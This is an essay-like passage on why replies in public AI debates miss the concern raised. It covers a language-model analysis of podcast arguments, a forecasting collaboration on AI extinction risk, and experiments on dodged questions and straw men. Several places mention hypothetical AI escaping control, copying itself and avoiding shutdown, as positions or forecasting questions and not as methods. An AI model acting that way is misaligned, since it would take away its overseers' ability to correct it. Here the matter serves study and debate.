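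Guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, but only about 5% of their forecasts. So listeners often have to guess what a speaker thinks is good or bad, which makes it harder to tell whether a reply is relevant. The unstated premises in the data are also guesses, because the models identified premises that would complete an argument, which is easier than showing that the guest believed them.

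### Three debates

The researchers applied the last three steps to existential risk, employment and human relationships.

| Topic | Optimistic conclusions | Pessimistic conclusions | Pairs compared | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 9,182 | 7,526 (82.0%) |
| Employment | 66 | 36 | 2,358 | 869 (36.9%) |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 1,030 | 265 (25.7%) |

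An optimist's and a pessimist's conclusions about jobs or relationships could usually both be true. One likely reason is that these topics are broader than existential risk. Most conclusions about existential risk are about whether AI will escape control or kill everyone, whereas conclusions about employment may concern truck drivers' wages, retraining or what people would do without work, so an optimist and a pessimist can easily be discussing different questions.

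When two conclusions did conflict, the models looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't depend on any other. The next table breaks these down for an average pair. The last row is the remainder after the first three.

| Root disagreements about | Existential risk | Employment | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
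| Facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values and definitions | 15.2% | 6.9% | 40.1% |

Facts were the most common type of premise, but the two sides seldom disagreed about them. Most of their disagreements about existential risk and jobs concerned what will happen or what causes what, so evidence could eventually settle many of them. Evidence is less likely to settle whether a friendship with software is a real friendship. (The figures for relationships come from only 65 conclusions. Disagreements about values and definitions were more common there than the mix of premises would predict, but the excess was not statistically significant.)

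### How far to trust the count

Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted. For 30 of the summaries, they wrote out the arguments themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one of the students had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers improved the procedure, the students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented.

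That is reassuring about the extraction, but the students did not check whether pairs of conclusions conflicted. All three models agreed on whether they did for 86.4% of the pairs on existential risk, 75.7% on employment and 73.1% on relationships. Their answers were not independent, because GPT-4.1 received the other two models' answers before giving its own.

The researchers designed the fifth step to miss as few conflicts as possible, so it probably flags too many. In 95 of the pairs it flagged, the models then found no clashing premises. One such pair was the economist Paul Krugman's view that automation is no different in kind from earlier upheavals and the AI researcher Andrew Ng's complaint that talk about controlling superhuman AI distracts from problems such as job losses. Leaving out all 95 pairs hardly changes the results, which become 81.4%, 35.3% and 24.8%.

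The published examples are more worrying, because at least three of the six pairs that the researchers set out in full as conflicting look compatible. In one, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expects the digital and physical worlds to blend until holograms are as common as physical objects, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that machines designed to capture human intimacy could destroy the foundations of society. A person could easily expect both. The two claims could also both be right in another pair, where Krugman says that a universal basic income isn't currently warranted because robots are not taking all our jobs, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee says that AI will displace routine jobs first, over 15 to 20 years.

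Six examples chosen as illustrations can't give an error rate, but we can calculate the effect of a hypothetical one. If the models caught every real conflict but also wrongly flagged 15% of the compatible pairs, the true rates would be about 79% for existential risk, 26% for employment and 13% for relationships. The rate for existential risk would be only slightly lower than reported, because few pairs on that topic are compatible, while the rate for relationships would be about half the reported one. Existential risk would still have a much higher rate than the other two topics.

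### Altman and Dalio on jobs

One of the clearer conflicts is between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio. In the models' summary, Altman expects AI to eliminate many jobs, improve others and create new ones, leaving society better off and richer, and he sees no cause for concern. Dalio also expects automation to displace workers and to be beneficial on average, but he says it produces dangerous inequality that won't go away without deliberate policies and that requires an emergency plan.

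An average gain doesn't answer a worry about who loses. Suppose AI raises nine people's yearly incomes by $10,000 each and lowers a tenth person's by $40,000. The group's total income rises by $50,000, an average of $5,000 per person, but the tenth person may still lose their house. Someone who answers that person's worry by citing the average is telling the truth, but the average doesn't make the loss smaller or less likely.

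The reply would be relevant if it were combined with another premise, such as that the new jobs will go to the people who lost the old ones, or that the winners will compensate the losers. Altman may believe something like the first. The models' list of his forecasts includes one that individuals, as well as society, will become much richer. If he meant nearly every individual, he was contradicting Dalio about who loses.

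The models found four root disagreements. Two are about causes, namely whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will correct itself. The other two are about values, namely whether the change is desirable on balance and whether something that benefits the average person can still be an emergency. Better wage data could help with the first two, but people who agreed on that data could still disagree about the others.

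The contradiction between Altman and Dalio depends heavily on the models' description of Altman's view as "not cause for concern". Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that governments would have to do most of the work to ease the change, which suggests at least some concern. If the phrase overstates his confidence, his view is closer to Dalio's than the summary suggests.

### Kuyda and Huberman on AI companions

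Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes the AI companion app Replika, told Fridman that 80% of the app's conversations made users feel better immediately. She concluded that conversational AI could reduce loneliness on a scale nothing else could match. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was worried about AI personas on dating platforms because he values and prefers real human interaction.

Huberman did not dispute Kuyda's measurements. Replying to him with the 80% would have been a mismatch without a further premise, such as that a companion is as good as a person if it makes you feel as good. Kuyda may believe something close to that, since the models attribute to her the unstated premise that AI can make a user feel deeply seen and understood. Huberman's preference would be just as poor a reply to her, because it doesn't show that a lonely person with nobody to talk to would be better off without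 the app.

The models counted this pair as a conflict, but it doesn't seem to meet their own test for one. A widower could agree with both Kuyda and Huberman if he was glad of an AI companion in the evenings but furious to discover that the woman he had been writing to on a dating site was software.

### Opposite conclusions and irrelevant arguments

Huberman was the guest on episode 393 and Kuyda on episode 121. Dalio appeared more than 300 episodes before Altman. Because the researchers put these pairs together afterwards, the 82% of existential-risk pairs that conflicted does not measure how often one speaker successfully rebutted the other.

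Two people replying to each other can reach opposite conclusions through arguments that address different questions. If one person says that AI will probably kill everyone and another says that it won't because it will create jobs, they disagree, but the argument about jobs is irrelevant. A reply can also be relevant without contradicting anything. For example, someone who says that a company's filters stop nine attacks in ten can agree that the tenth is dangerous.

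The researchers' catalogue of arguments contains a more realistic case. Twelve guests made the most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that left no place for people. On the optimistic side, ten guests argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. As in the Munk Debate, that argument concerns when a dangerous system might arrive, not what it would do. A less common optimistic argument, which LeCun has also made, is that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, and this directly contradicts the pessimists.

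Still, the 82% counts against the idea that the debate about existential risk is mostly a misunderstanding. If the optimists had meant only that today's chatbots are harmless, and the pessimists only that some future system might not be, one person could have held both views, and the models should have found most pairs compatible. Even allowing for a fair number of errors, about four in five pairs conflict.

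The figure is not the share of people who disagree. A single optimistic conclusion can appear in as many as 106 pairs, so a few sweeping ones have a large effect. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen's conclusion that existential-risk arguments are "unfounded speculation" must conflict with nearly every conclusion on the other side. Fridman's guests also aren't a random sample of people who argue about AI.

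### Eight weeks of discussion

A better test of misunderstanding is to have opponents listen to each other and see whether they still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

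The study included 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This gave the participants a shared date and definition, which the Munk debaters did not fully have.

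The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and found that the two groups described each other's positions well. Both said, for instance, that a strong sceptical argument was how hard it would be to kill everybody. But the sceptics also listed the arguments that there is little evidence AI systems will want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon, and neither is a heading in the concerned group's version. The researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and some participants said the other group had misunderstood them.

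| Median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Even that overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

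This was the second such attempt, after a larger tournament the year before in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often switch sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

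The sceptics were more worried than the 0.12% figure suggests. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics' median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, but the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm, which may be part of the reason the forecasts were closer.

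The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

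Different evidence also mattered to each side. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. So a concerned speaker who cites slow progress in safety research may offer good evidence that hardly changes a sceptic's mind. To an observer, the two can seem to be talking past each other even though they understand each other.

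A precise question can still leave out part of a concern. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction confusing. Greenblatt thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than "extremely bad outcomes" from AI in general.

Like the 82% figure, the project supports the view that people can understand each other and still disagree about existential risk. But the organisers picked participants for being collaborative and had moderators ready to step in if a discussion became combative. Senators and podcast guests don't speak under these conditions, and may miss the point far more often.

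### Counting replies directly

Someone would have to examine actual exchanges to find out how often public replies miss the concern. The podcast contains many, such as Fridman's question to Yann LeCun about biological weapons and LeCun's answer. But Koçak and colleagues left out Fridman's side in their first step, so their data don't show which concern a guest was answering.

Researchers who study political interviews have counted for decades how often politicians answer the question they were asked. In *Slippery politicians*, the psychologist Peter Bull describes an analysis of 33 televised interviews with British party leaders that counted an answer as a reply only if it gave the information requested. *Ducking and Diving*, a study of Japanese political interviews, cites earlier findings that politicians directly answered fewer than 40% of questions in Britain and Taiwan, and fewer than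 10% in Japan. A similar count for arguments about AI would need figures like these for comparison, because otherwise ordinary political evasiveness might look peculiar to AI.

Schemes for classifying evasion vary a good deal. *Ducking and Diving* mentions lists of eight, 13 and 35 ways to avoid a question. A more recent scheme has nine labels in three groups, which *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) sets out:

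- A clear reply is explicit.
- An ambivalent reply is implicit, too general or partial, or it dodges or deflects the question.
- In a clear non-reply, the speaker declines to answer, claims not to know or asks for clarification.

Researchers have applied this scheme to 3,756 questions and answers from White House interview transcripts. In the part used for training software, 31% of the answers were clear replies, 59% were ambivalent and 10% were clear non-replies, according to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

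The scheme requires coders to split a multi-part question before they classify the answer. For Richard Blumenthal's two-part question in 2023, they would record an explicit reply about jobs and a dodge about Altman's biggest nightmare. A coder who treated the question as one item would have to call the whole answer partial, without recording which part Altman answered and which he dodged.

But an answer can be perfectly clear and still have no bearing on the danger. Altman's "disastrous", in reply to Ted Cruz's question about government approval, is one example. A count of mismatches would therefore need more than a scheme for evasion. It could work like this:

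1. Choose exchanges at random from a defined set, such as every congressional hearing on AI in one year, instead of collecting the ones that people complained about.
2. Write down the premises of each concern before reading the reply, and set aside concerns that are too vague.
3. Record separately whether the reply answers the question, makes the harm less likely if true, or bears only on a proposed remedy.
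4. Where the reply seems irrelevant, search the speaker's other statements for a linking premise.
5. Treat replies from people who warn about AI in exactly the same way.

The fourth step would take the most time, which limits how many exchanges anyone could code. If 30% of the exchanges were mismatches, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way with 400 exchanges and about nine with 100.

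### When two coders disagree

Coders sometimes classify the same reply differently, especially when they have many categories. In *PolERo* (2026), a Romanian dataset that uses the same nine labels, all three coders agreed on the broad group for 87.2% of the answers in the test set, but on the exact label for only 69.6%. Deflection, in which a speaker acknowledges the question before moving away from it, was the hardest label to apply consistently. A first count of mismatches should probably use a few broad categories, because coders can tell that an answer missed the concern without deciding whether it was a dodge or a deflection.

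The percentage of agreement is also flattering, because two coders will often agree by luck. Suppose they classify 100 replies as answering the concern or not:

| | Second coder: answers | Second coder: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: answers** | 50 | 10 |
| **First coder: does not** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 replies, and each marks 60 as answering. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "answers" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both would have said "does not" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

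(0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *PolERo* uses 0.6 as the threshold for "substantial" agreement on a closely related measure, so these coders fall just short.

The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If each coder had marked 80 of the 100 replies as answering the concern and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa only about 0.38. This could easily happen in a count of mismatches if most replies are relevant.

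Kappa also can't show that the coders are right. Two coders who think fears about AI are silly may agree that a dismissive reply settles the matter, even though two coders who share those fears might agree that it misses the point. It would be better to hire one coder from each group.

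## Why listeners miss the mismatch

Unlike a coder, who can read a transcript slowly and look back at the question, an audience usually hears the question once and then listens to an answer lasting a minute or more. Experiments with a mock political debate suggest that many listeners have forgotten the question by the end of the answer.

### One speech after three questions

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) describes four experiments. Participants heard a debate in which the first speaker answered a question about education and the second gave a short speech about the cost of health care. The wording of the speech stayed the same, but the question before it changed. Some participants heard a question about health care, which the speech answered. Others heard one about "the rising drug problem in America", which the researchers call a similar question. In the second experiment,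 a third group heard a question about the War on Terror.

Participants then had to pick the second speaker's question from four options: education, health care, the drug problem or the War on Terror. Another 48 people read the speech by itself, with time to think, and 94% matched it with health care and hardly any with the drug problem.

| Experiment | Participants | Recalled the question after a direct answer | Recalled it after an answer to a similar question | Recall in a further condition |
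|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (video) | 333 | 85% | 45% | 69% after the similar answer, among people watching for dodges |
| 2 (audio) | 243 | 82% | 54% | 70% after an answer to a dissimilar question |
| 3 (video) | 275 | 84% | 67% | 84% after a direct but halting answer |
| 4 (video) | 288 | 85% | 39% | 88% after the similar answer, with the question on screen |

In the first experiment, 40% of the people who heard the drug question thought it had been about health care. Recall depended heavily on what people were listening for. The researchers told some participants to notice whether they liked the speakers, told others to notice whether the speakers answered the questions, and gave the rest no task. After the similar answer, 69% of those watching for dodges recalled the question, compared with 39% of those with no task and 25% of those judging the speakers. Guessing among four options would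 also give 25%.

In the second experiment, when the speaker answered the question about the War on Terror with a speech about health care, 70% of listeners remembered the question. They also rated him lower on a scale from 1 to 6 that combined trust, liking, honesty and ability, giving him 2.75, compared with 3.46 when he answered the question. For the similar question he scored 3.28, which was not significantly lower than for a direct answer.

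For the third experiment, the speaker also recorded a version full of pauses and "um"s. He scored 2.78 when he stumbled through an answer to the right question and 3.24 when he smoothly answered the wrong one. A nervous expert who tries to answer a hard question about AI may therefore make a worse impression than a practised speaker who ignores it.

### Good faith and limited attention

Rogers and Norton base their explanation partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in conversation normally expect each other to cooperate, which includes keeping their remarks relevant. Listeners who expect an answer to be relevant have little reason to check whether it is.

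Listeners also miss the mismatch because their attention is limited. In a well-known experiment, many people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Rogers and Norton think that people who encounter a new speaker automatically try to work out whether they like and trust that person, which leaves less attention for comparing the answer with the question.

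The first experiment gives this idea some support, because people with no task did nearly as badly as people who were judging the speakers. The gap between 39% and 25% was not statistically significant, but with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers say the causal explanation needs more work.

Speakers can also make a dodge harder to notice. The speech in the experiments begins "I am glad you asked me about this" and doesn't mention "health care" until about two-thirds of the way through. In *Answers and evasions*, Clayman (2001) found that people in broadcast news interviews who covertly resist a question take steps to make their resistance less conspicuous.

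Besides stopping listeners from checking, good faith may lead them to supply a missing connection between the question and the reply. On Grice's account, a listener who hears an apparently irrelevant remark looks for an unstated meaning that would make it relevant. Someone who heard the health-care speech after the drug question might assume the speaker meant that addicts can't afford treatment. He never said so, but that assumption would make the speech a reasonable answer.

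### What recall does and does not measure

Remembering a question is different from noticing that nobody answered it. The listener who thought of addicts could remember the question and see nothing wrong with the answer. Another might notice the dodge but later forget whether the question had been about drugs or terrorism. Rogers and Norton count the first listener as having detected the dodge and the second as having missed it.

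Some listeners who forget a question can also work it out from the answer. Suppose that 40 people in 100 remember the question whatever the speaker says, 45 forget it and infer it from the answer, and 15 get it wrong either way. Then 85 identify the question correctly after a direct answer and 40 after a dodge. Those figures are close to the results of the first experiment, even though the dodge in this example made nobody forget the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dodging makes listeners forget. The speaker benefits either way, because 45 people leave thinking that he answered the question.

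The size of the effect is also uncertain. Among participants who watched the same video with no special task, 39% recalled the drug question in the first and fourth experiments, but 67% did in the third. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Because all four experiments used the same speech, some of the results may also depend on its wording or on the questions. For example, the War on Terror may have been easier to remember than the drug problem.

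Popular accounts have made the findings sound stronger than they are. Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* reports that "almost none" of the people who heard the drug question could remember it, but 54% did in the experiment it describes.

### Later experiments on dodging

Listeners sometimes notice a dodge. The communication researcher David Clementson made videos in which a reporter questioned an actor playing a politician. In some versions the politician changed the subject once or gave a terse "no comment". Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, reports that both kinds of evasion made him seem less trustworthy to 200 students and 200 older citizens. This fits the earlier results if he strayed far enough from the question for people to notice. Participants who identified with either main American party were better than unaligned participants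 at spotting the change of subject. Rogers and Norton, by contrast, had found that voters missed dodges as often as non-voters did.

A more recent study, *Overcoming Deceptive Evasions in Earnings Calls*, looked at business rather than politics. Its experiments concerned the calls in which company managers answer questions about their results. Investors missed subtle dodges there too. But investors in a suspicious frame of mind, defined here as suspending judgement and considering other explanations, were better at telling evasions from proper answers, and they didn't rate the proper answers lower.

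Suspicion can be less fair when an accusation prompts it. Clementson and Xie (2020), in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*, showed 125 Democrats and 125 Republicans a real news interview, with or without the journalist accusing the speaker of evasion. Participants became suspicious, then perceived deception, and then distrusted the speaker, but whether they perceived deception also depended on which side the speaker was on.

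Opponents are not reliable judges of evasion either. Ohio State University's *No, presidential candidates don’t usually dodge tough questions* (2016) describes Clementson's analysis of 14 American presidential debates, in which candidates accused each other of evasion 54 times. The accused went off topic in no more than 35% of those cases, and even then they had mentioned the topic. This measure may be slightly unfair to the accusers, because an answer can stay on topic and still miss the point. Even so, an audience that trusts one AI expert's complaint that another is evasive may often be wrong.

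### When a straw man works

To spot a straw man, a listener has to remember both the question and what the opponent said. Despite this demand on memory, the experiments mostly don't show that distortions are very persuasive.

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) summarises a 2009 study by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman in which people chose between two fictitious political candidates. In some versions, one candidate's statement contained a straw man. Overall, the straw man made no difference to which candidate people preferred. It helped the candidate when people thought the election was in a distant state, but not when they thought it was in their own. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. The researchers concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't thinking carefully about the message.

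Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) found that people accept a straw man more readily when it attacks an opponent's argument than when it attacks the standpoint the argument supports. If that holds for AI, listeners would more readily accept a misstatement of why someone wants a pause in AI development than a misstatement of whether they want one. Schumann and colleagues also found that people accepted a straw man more readily when its two arguments were placed side by side than when a causal connective joined them. Younis describes a later study of theirs in which the French word *puisque* ("since") made distortions less acceptable, perhaps because it alerted people that the speaker was attributing something to the opponent. Across these studies, people agreed less with a speaker who used a straw man than with one who made a comparable fair reply.

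Younis then ran three experiments of his own, with 200 people in each. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, misrepresented it, or didn't restate it. The second speaker then argued for the other charity, using the same argument in all three conditions.

| Rating, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Misrepresentation compared with an accurate restatement | Misrepresentation compared with no restatement |
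|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Reasonableness | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| Persuasiveness | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Misrepresenting his opponent made the speaker look worse, but it didn't make his argument less persuasive. This is sensible, because an unfair speaker can still have a good reason for preferring a charity. An audience can therefore notice a distortion and still be just as convinced. Restating the opponent's view accurately had no advantage over leaving it out.

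These participants had the original statement to compare with the misrepresentation. In a separate check, 81 people rated the misrepresentations 2.54 out of 7 for accuracy and the fair versions 4.88. People who follow arguments about AI often don't have the original statement. Someone who hears on a podcast that critics of AI believe chatbots are conscious may never have read those critics.

There is a little evidence that a distortion can also affect memory. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, showed 20 left-wing participants pairs of political arguments, each on screen for about seven seconds. In one pair, the first speaker wanted to help refugees fleeing war, and the second objected to letting "anyone and everyone" into the country. They then answered yes-or-no questions about what the first speaker had said, and made more mistakes when the question used the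 distorted version. But the right answer was no for the distorted versions and yes for the undistorted ones, so people who say yes when they are unsure would produce the same pattern without any change in their memories. Whether participants agreed with the argument had no significant effect, though 20 people are too few to rule one out.

### One word for several concerns

None of these experiments used debates about AI, but they suggest that mismatches in those debates may be hard to notice because different concerns share the same words. The exchanges below are invented.

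| Shared word | Question | Reply | Why the reply misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Will a few people control AI for everyone else? | Humans will stay in control, because our engineers can shut down any system. | The engineers may take orders from those few people. |
| Safety | Is it safe to build a system that might resist being switched off? | Safety comes first, so we have added protections for teenagers. | The protections don't affect whether the system resists. |
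| Risk | What is the risk that AI helps someone release a virus? | The real risk is falling behind China. | Staying ahead doesn't make the virus harder to produce. |

Each reply is related to its question much as health care is to the drug problem, and far more closely than health care is to terrorism. If the earlier results apply here, many listeners would mistake these replies for answers.

However, the hypothesis goes further than the evidence. Rogers and Norton chose questions about subjects similar to the speech's, not questions that shared its words. The speech never uses the word "drug", for example. Shared words may hide a mismatch better than a similar subject does, or they may have no additional effect.

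Shared words could also mislead listeners who remember the question correctly. Someone who forgets that the question was about drugs has a lapse of attention or memory. But someone who hears the exchange about control may remember that the question was about control and still not realise that the reply uses the word in a different sense. That person would pass a multiple-choice test of recall. They would miss the mismatch because they don't know that human oversight and control by a few are separate matters, so paying closer attention might not help.

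AI audiences may not be so easily misled. People with strong views may listen for evasions, as the partisans in Clementson's study seem to have done. Another speaker may object, as Gary Marcus did in the Senate. And some listeners who accept a reply believe the linking premise that makes it relevant, so they haven't missed anything.

### An experiment that would help

A researcher could keep the reply the same and change only the question, as Rogers and Norton did, but use questions that separate shared words from shared subjects. The reply might be, "People will always stay in control of these systems, because our engineers can stop any of them within a second." Participants would hear it after one of four questions:

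1. Could your engineers stop a system that went wrong?
2. Will a few people control these systems for everyone else?
3. Will a few people make these decisions for everyone else?
4. Will the data centres use too much water?

The reply answers the first question and is obviously irrelevant to the fourth. The second and third raise almost the same concern, but only the second contains the word "control". Before the experiment, people not taking part in it would read the exchanges slowly to check whether the reply seems equally irrelevant to the second and third questions.

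Besides testing recall, the researcher would ask participants whether the danger in the question would be smaller if everything the speaker said were true, and why. Their reasons would show which of them had supplied a premise linking the reply to the danger. If 50% noticed the mismatch after the third question and 35% after the second, the experiment would need about 170 people per question for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a ten-point gap equally reliably would take nearly 400 people per question.

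If people missed the mismatch more often after the second question, the shared word would be the cause. If they missed it equally often after both, the similar subject would be a better explanation. If nearly everyone noticed it both times, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for this reply. One ambiguous sentence isn't enough to settle the question, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment with other words, such as "safety" and "risk", and with replies from both people who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings.

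### Keeping the question on screen

The fourth experiment in the 2011 paper tested whether keeping the text of the question on screen during the answer helped listeners remember it. Among people who heard the speaker answer a similar question, 88% of those who saw the text could afterwards recall the question actually asked, compared with 39% of those who didn't. The organisers of a debate about AI could easily display the questions in the same way.

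Rogers and Norton point out that television captions are often as vague as "the economy", which may even help a speaker who answers a different question about the economy. The caption "AI safety" would be at least as bad, since all three replies in the table above would fit it. Even displaying the full question might not help if its key word is ambiguous. "Who will control AI?" leaves room for an answer about engineers and off switches, whereas "What will stop the owners of AI companies from dominating everyone else?" makes clear who would act and what harm they would do. Adding a third version of the second question, with the full text on screen, would show whether listeners need a reminder or a clearer question.

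A broadcaster can also ask the audience to watch for dodges. In the first experiment, asking people to do this raised recall from 39% to 69%. In *Great Debate*, Badger describes how Fox invited viewers of the 2012 Republican primary debates to label their comments on Twitter "#dodge" or "#answer". The labels might reflect whom the viewers supported as much as they reflect the answers.

Neither remedy forces a speaker to answer the question. In one of the debates that season, the moderator John King asked Mitt Romney to name the public's biggest misconception about him, and Romney talked about restoring America's promise. When King reminded him of the question, Romney said that King could ask what he wanted, but "I get to give the answers I want." King said "Fair enough" and accepted the reply.

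## How many-sided debates and their formats produce mismatches

In the experiments on dodging, many listeners lost track of the question in a debate between only two speakers. Public arguments about AI have far more speakers, so people replying can also lose track of who said what.

### Players, positions and places

In *Polylogical fallacies* (2013), the philosopher Marcin Lewiński uses "polylogue" to mean an argument among several parties who hold different positions. A party can be a group, as long as its members consistently argue for the same thing. Four parties form six pairs of possible opponents, and six parties form 15.

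A polylogue starts from an open question, one with many possible answers, such as "What is the greatest danger from AI?" Refuting one answer doesn't establish another, as it would for a yes-or-no question like "Does AI pose an existential threat?" In Lewiński's example, a group is choosing a flight from Lisbon to Windsor. One person suggests an American Airlines flight that takes 16 hours and costs €800. Another finds a British Airways flight that takes 14 hours for the same price, and seems to have won the argument until a third finds an Air Canada flight that takes 12. Lewiński and Aakhus (2022) therefore hold, in *Normative Evaluation of Polylogues*, that arguing for a position means arguing against every position incompatible with it.

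Positions on AI are often compatible, though. The travellers will buy only one kind of ticket, but misuse and loss of control can both be real dangers. People need to choose between them only when they ask which deserves money or attention first.

Lewiński and Mark Aakhus, of Rutgers University, apply the idea to a real controversy in *Toward Polylogical Analysis Of Argumentation* (2014). They analyze a *New York Times* report on trains carrying oil from fracking, the injection of liquid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. American oil shipments by rail grew from 9,500 carloads in 2008 to 400,000 in 2013. An oil train exploded in Quebec in July 2013, killing 47 people, and another crashed and burned in Casselton, North Dakota, that December.

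Lewiński and Aakhus sort the dispute into players, positions and places, and find that the "critics" the journalists set against "producers" wanted different things. Railway companies wanted safer tank cars, apparently because accidents could hold back the oil business. The freight car owners, also part of the industry, thought the existing cars already gave substantial protection. Many people in Casselton wanted to slow down both the trains and oil production. A producer could answer the railway companies by showing that the existing cars wouldn't hurt sales, but this would not make the residents any safer.

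The places included a local café, a meeting between rail executives and regulators, the home of an assistant fire chief whose wife wanted to move away, and the newspaper itself. Players can look for the place that suits them best, change its rules or set up a new one. The oil industry's trade association, for instance, promised regulators its own test data on the oil, which left the industry in control of what others learned.

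### Answering the wrong opponent

A speaker facing several opponents can answer one as if that person held another's view. Lewiński calls this a collateral straw man. He illustrates it with an invented exchange among three candidates in Egypt's 2012 presidential election. Morsi, an Islamist, says the people want a new Islamic order. Shafiq, an official of the fallen regime, warns that more revolution would create a second Iran. Sabahy, who opposes both the old regime and Islamist rule, says more revolution need not lead to that. Shafiq then accuses Sabahy of inconsistency, wrongly attributing to him Morsi's claim that the people want an Islamic order.

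Shafiq describes a real opponent's view accurately but attributes it to the wrong person. His mistake therefore differs from a hollow man, which is a view that nobody holds.

The same thing can easily happen on a panel about AI. Suppose Ben predicts that a superintelligent system will escape control and take over, and Ana says that terrorists could use a model to help them make a virus. Carl, a critic, tells Ana that software has no desires, so it isn't going to rise up and replace us. His reply is relevant to Ben's prediction, but it doesn't weaken Ana's concern, because terrorists can want to cause harm even if software can't. Carl may be sincere, since he did hear someone predict a takeover.

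Ana and Ben are easy to confuse because they may want the same safety tests and sign the same statements. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that in 2023 many prominent researchers signed a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence leaves out how extinction would happen, so a critic replying to one of the signers has to guess what that person has in mind.

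Meredith Whittaker's remark about consciousness, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton's warning, may be a real example of such a mismatch. Some people think chatbots are conscious, but Hinton hadn't said so.

People who warn about AI can make the same mistake. Someone might answer Timnit Gebru's complaint about "fearmongering" by saying that AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. But Gebru and her co-authors had asked for laws to regulate those companies. The reply would better suit David Sacks, who also complained of fear-mongering but objected to state regulation.

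### Is it a new fallacy?

Cathal Woods, who commented on Lewiński's paper at the conference, thought that the presence of many parties might lead to a fallacy without being what is wrong with it, according to The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 1*. He said much the same about the false dilemma, in which a speaker treats two options as the only ones. Lewiński's *Response to my commentator* (2013) deals mainly with the false dilemma. He argued that textbooks list errors of logic, knowledge, ethics and conversation without a consistent theory of why they are all fallacies, and that the polylogue could help supply one.

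Woods seems to be right about the collateral straw man, because it meets the three conditions for an ordinary one: Carl attributes a position to Ana, Ana holds a different one, and Carl criticises the first as though she held it. Lewiński accepts that a two-party analysis can easily detect the fault, but he thinks it misses how the fault arises. The cause matters because it suggests a remedy. A critic who has invented a ridiculous opponent needs to read what real opponents have written, whereas Carl has understood Ben correctly and only needs to ask Ana whether she agrees with Ben.

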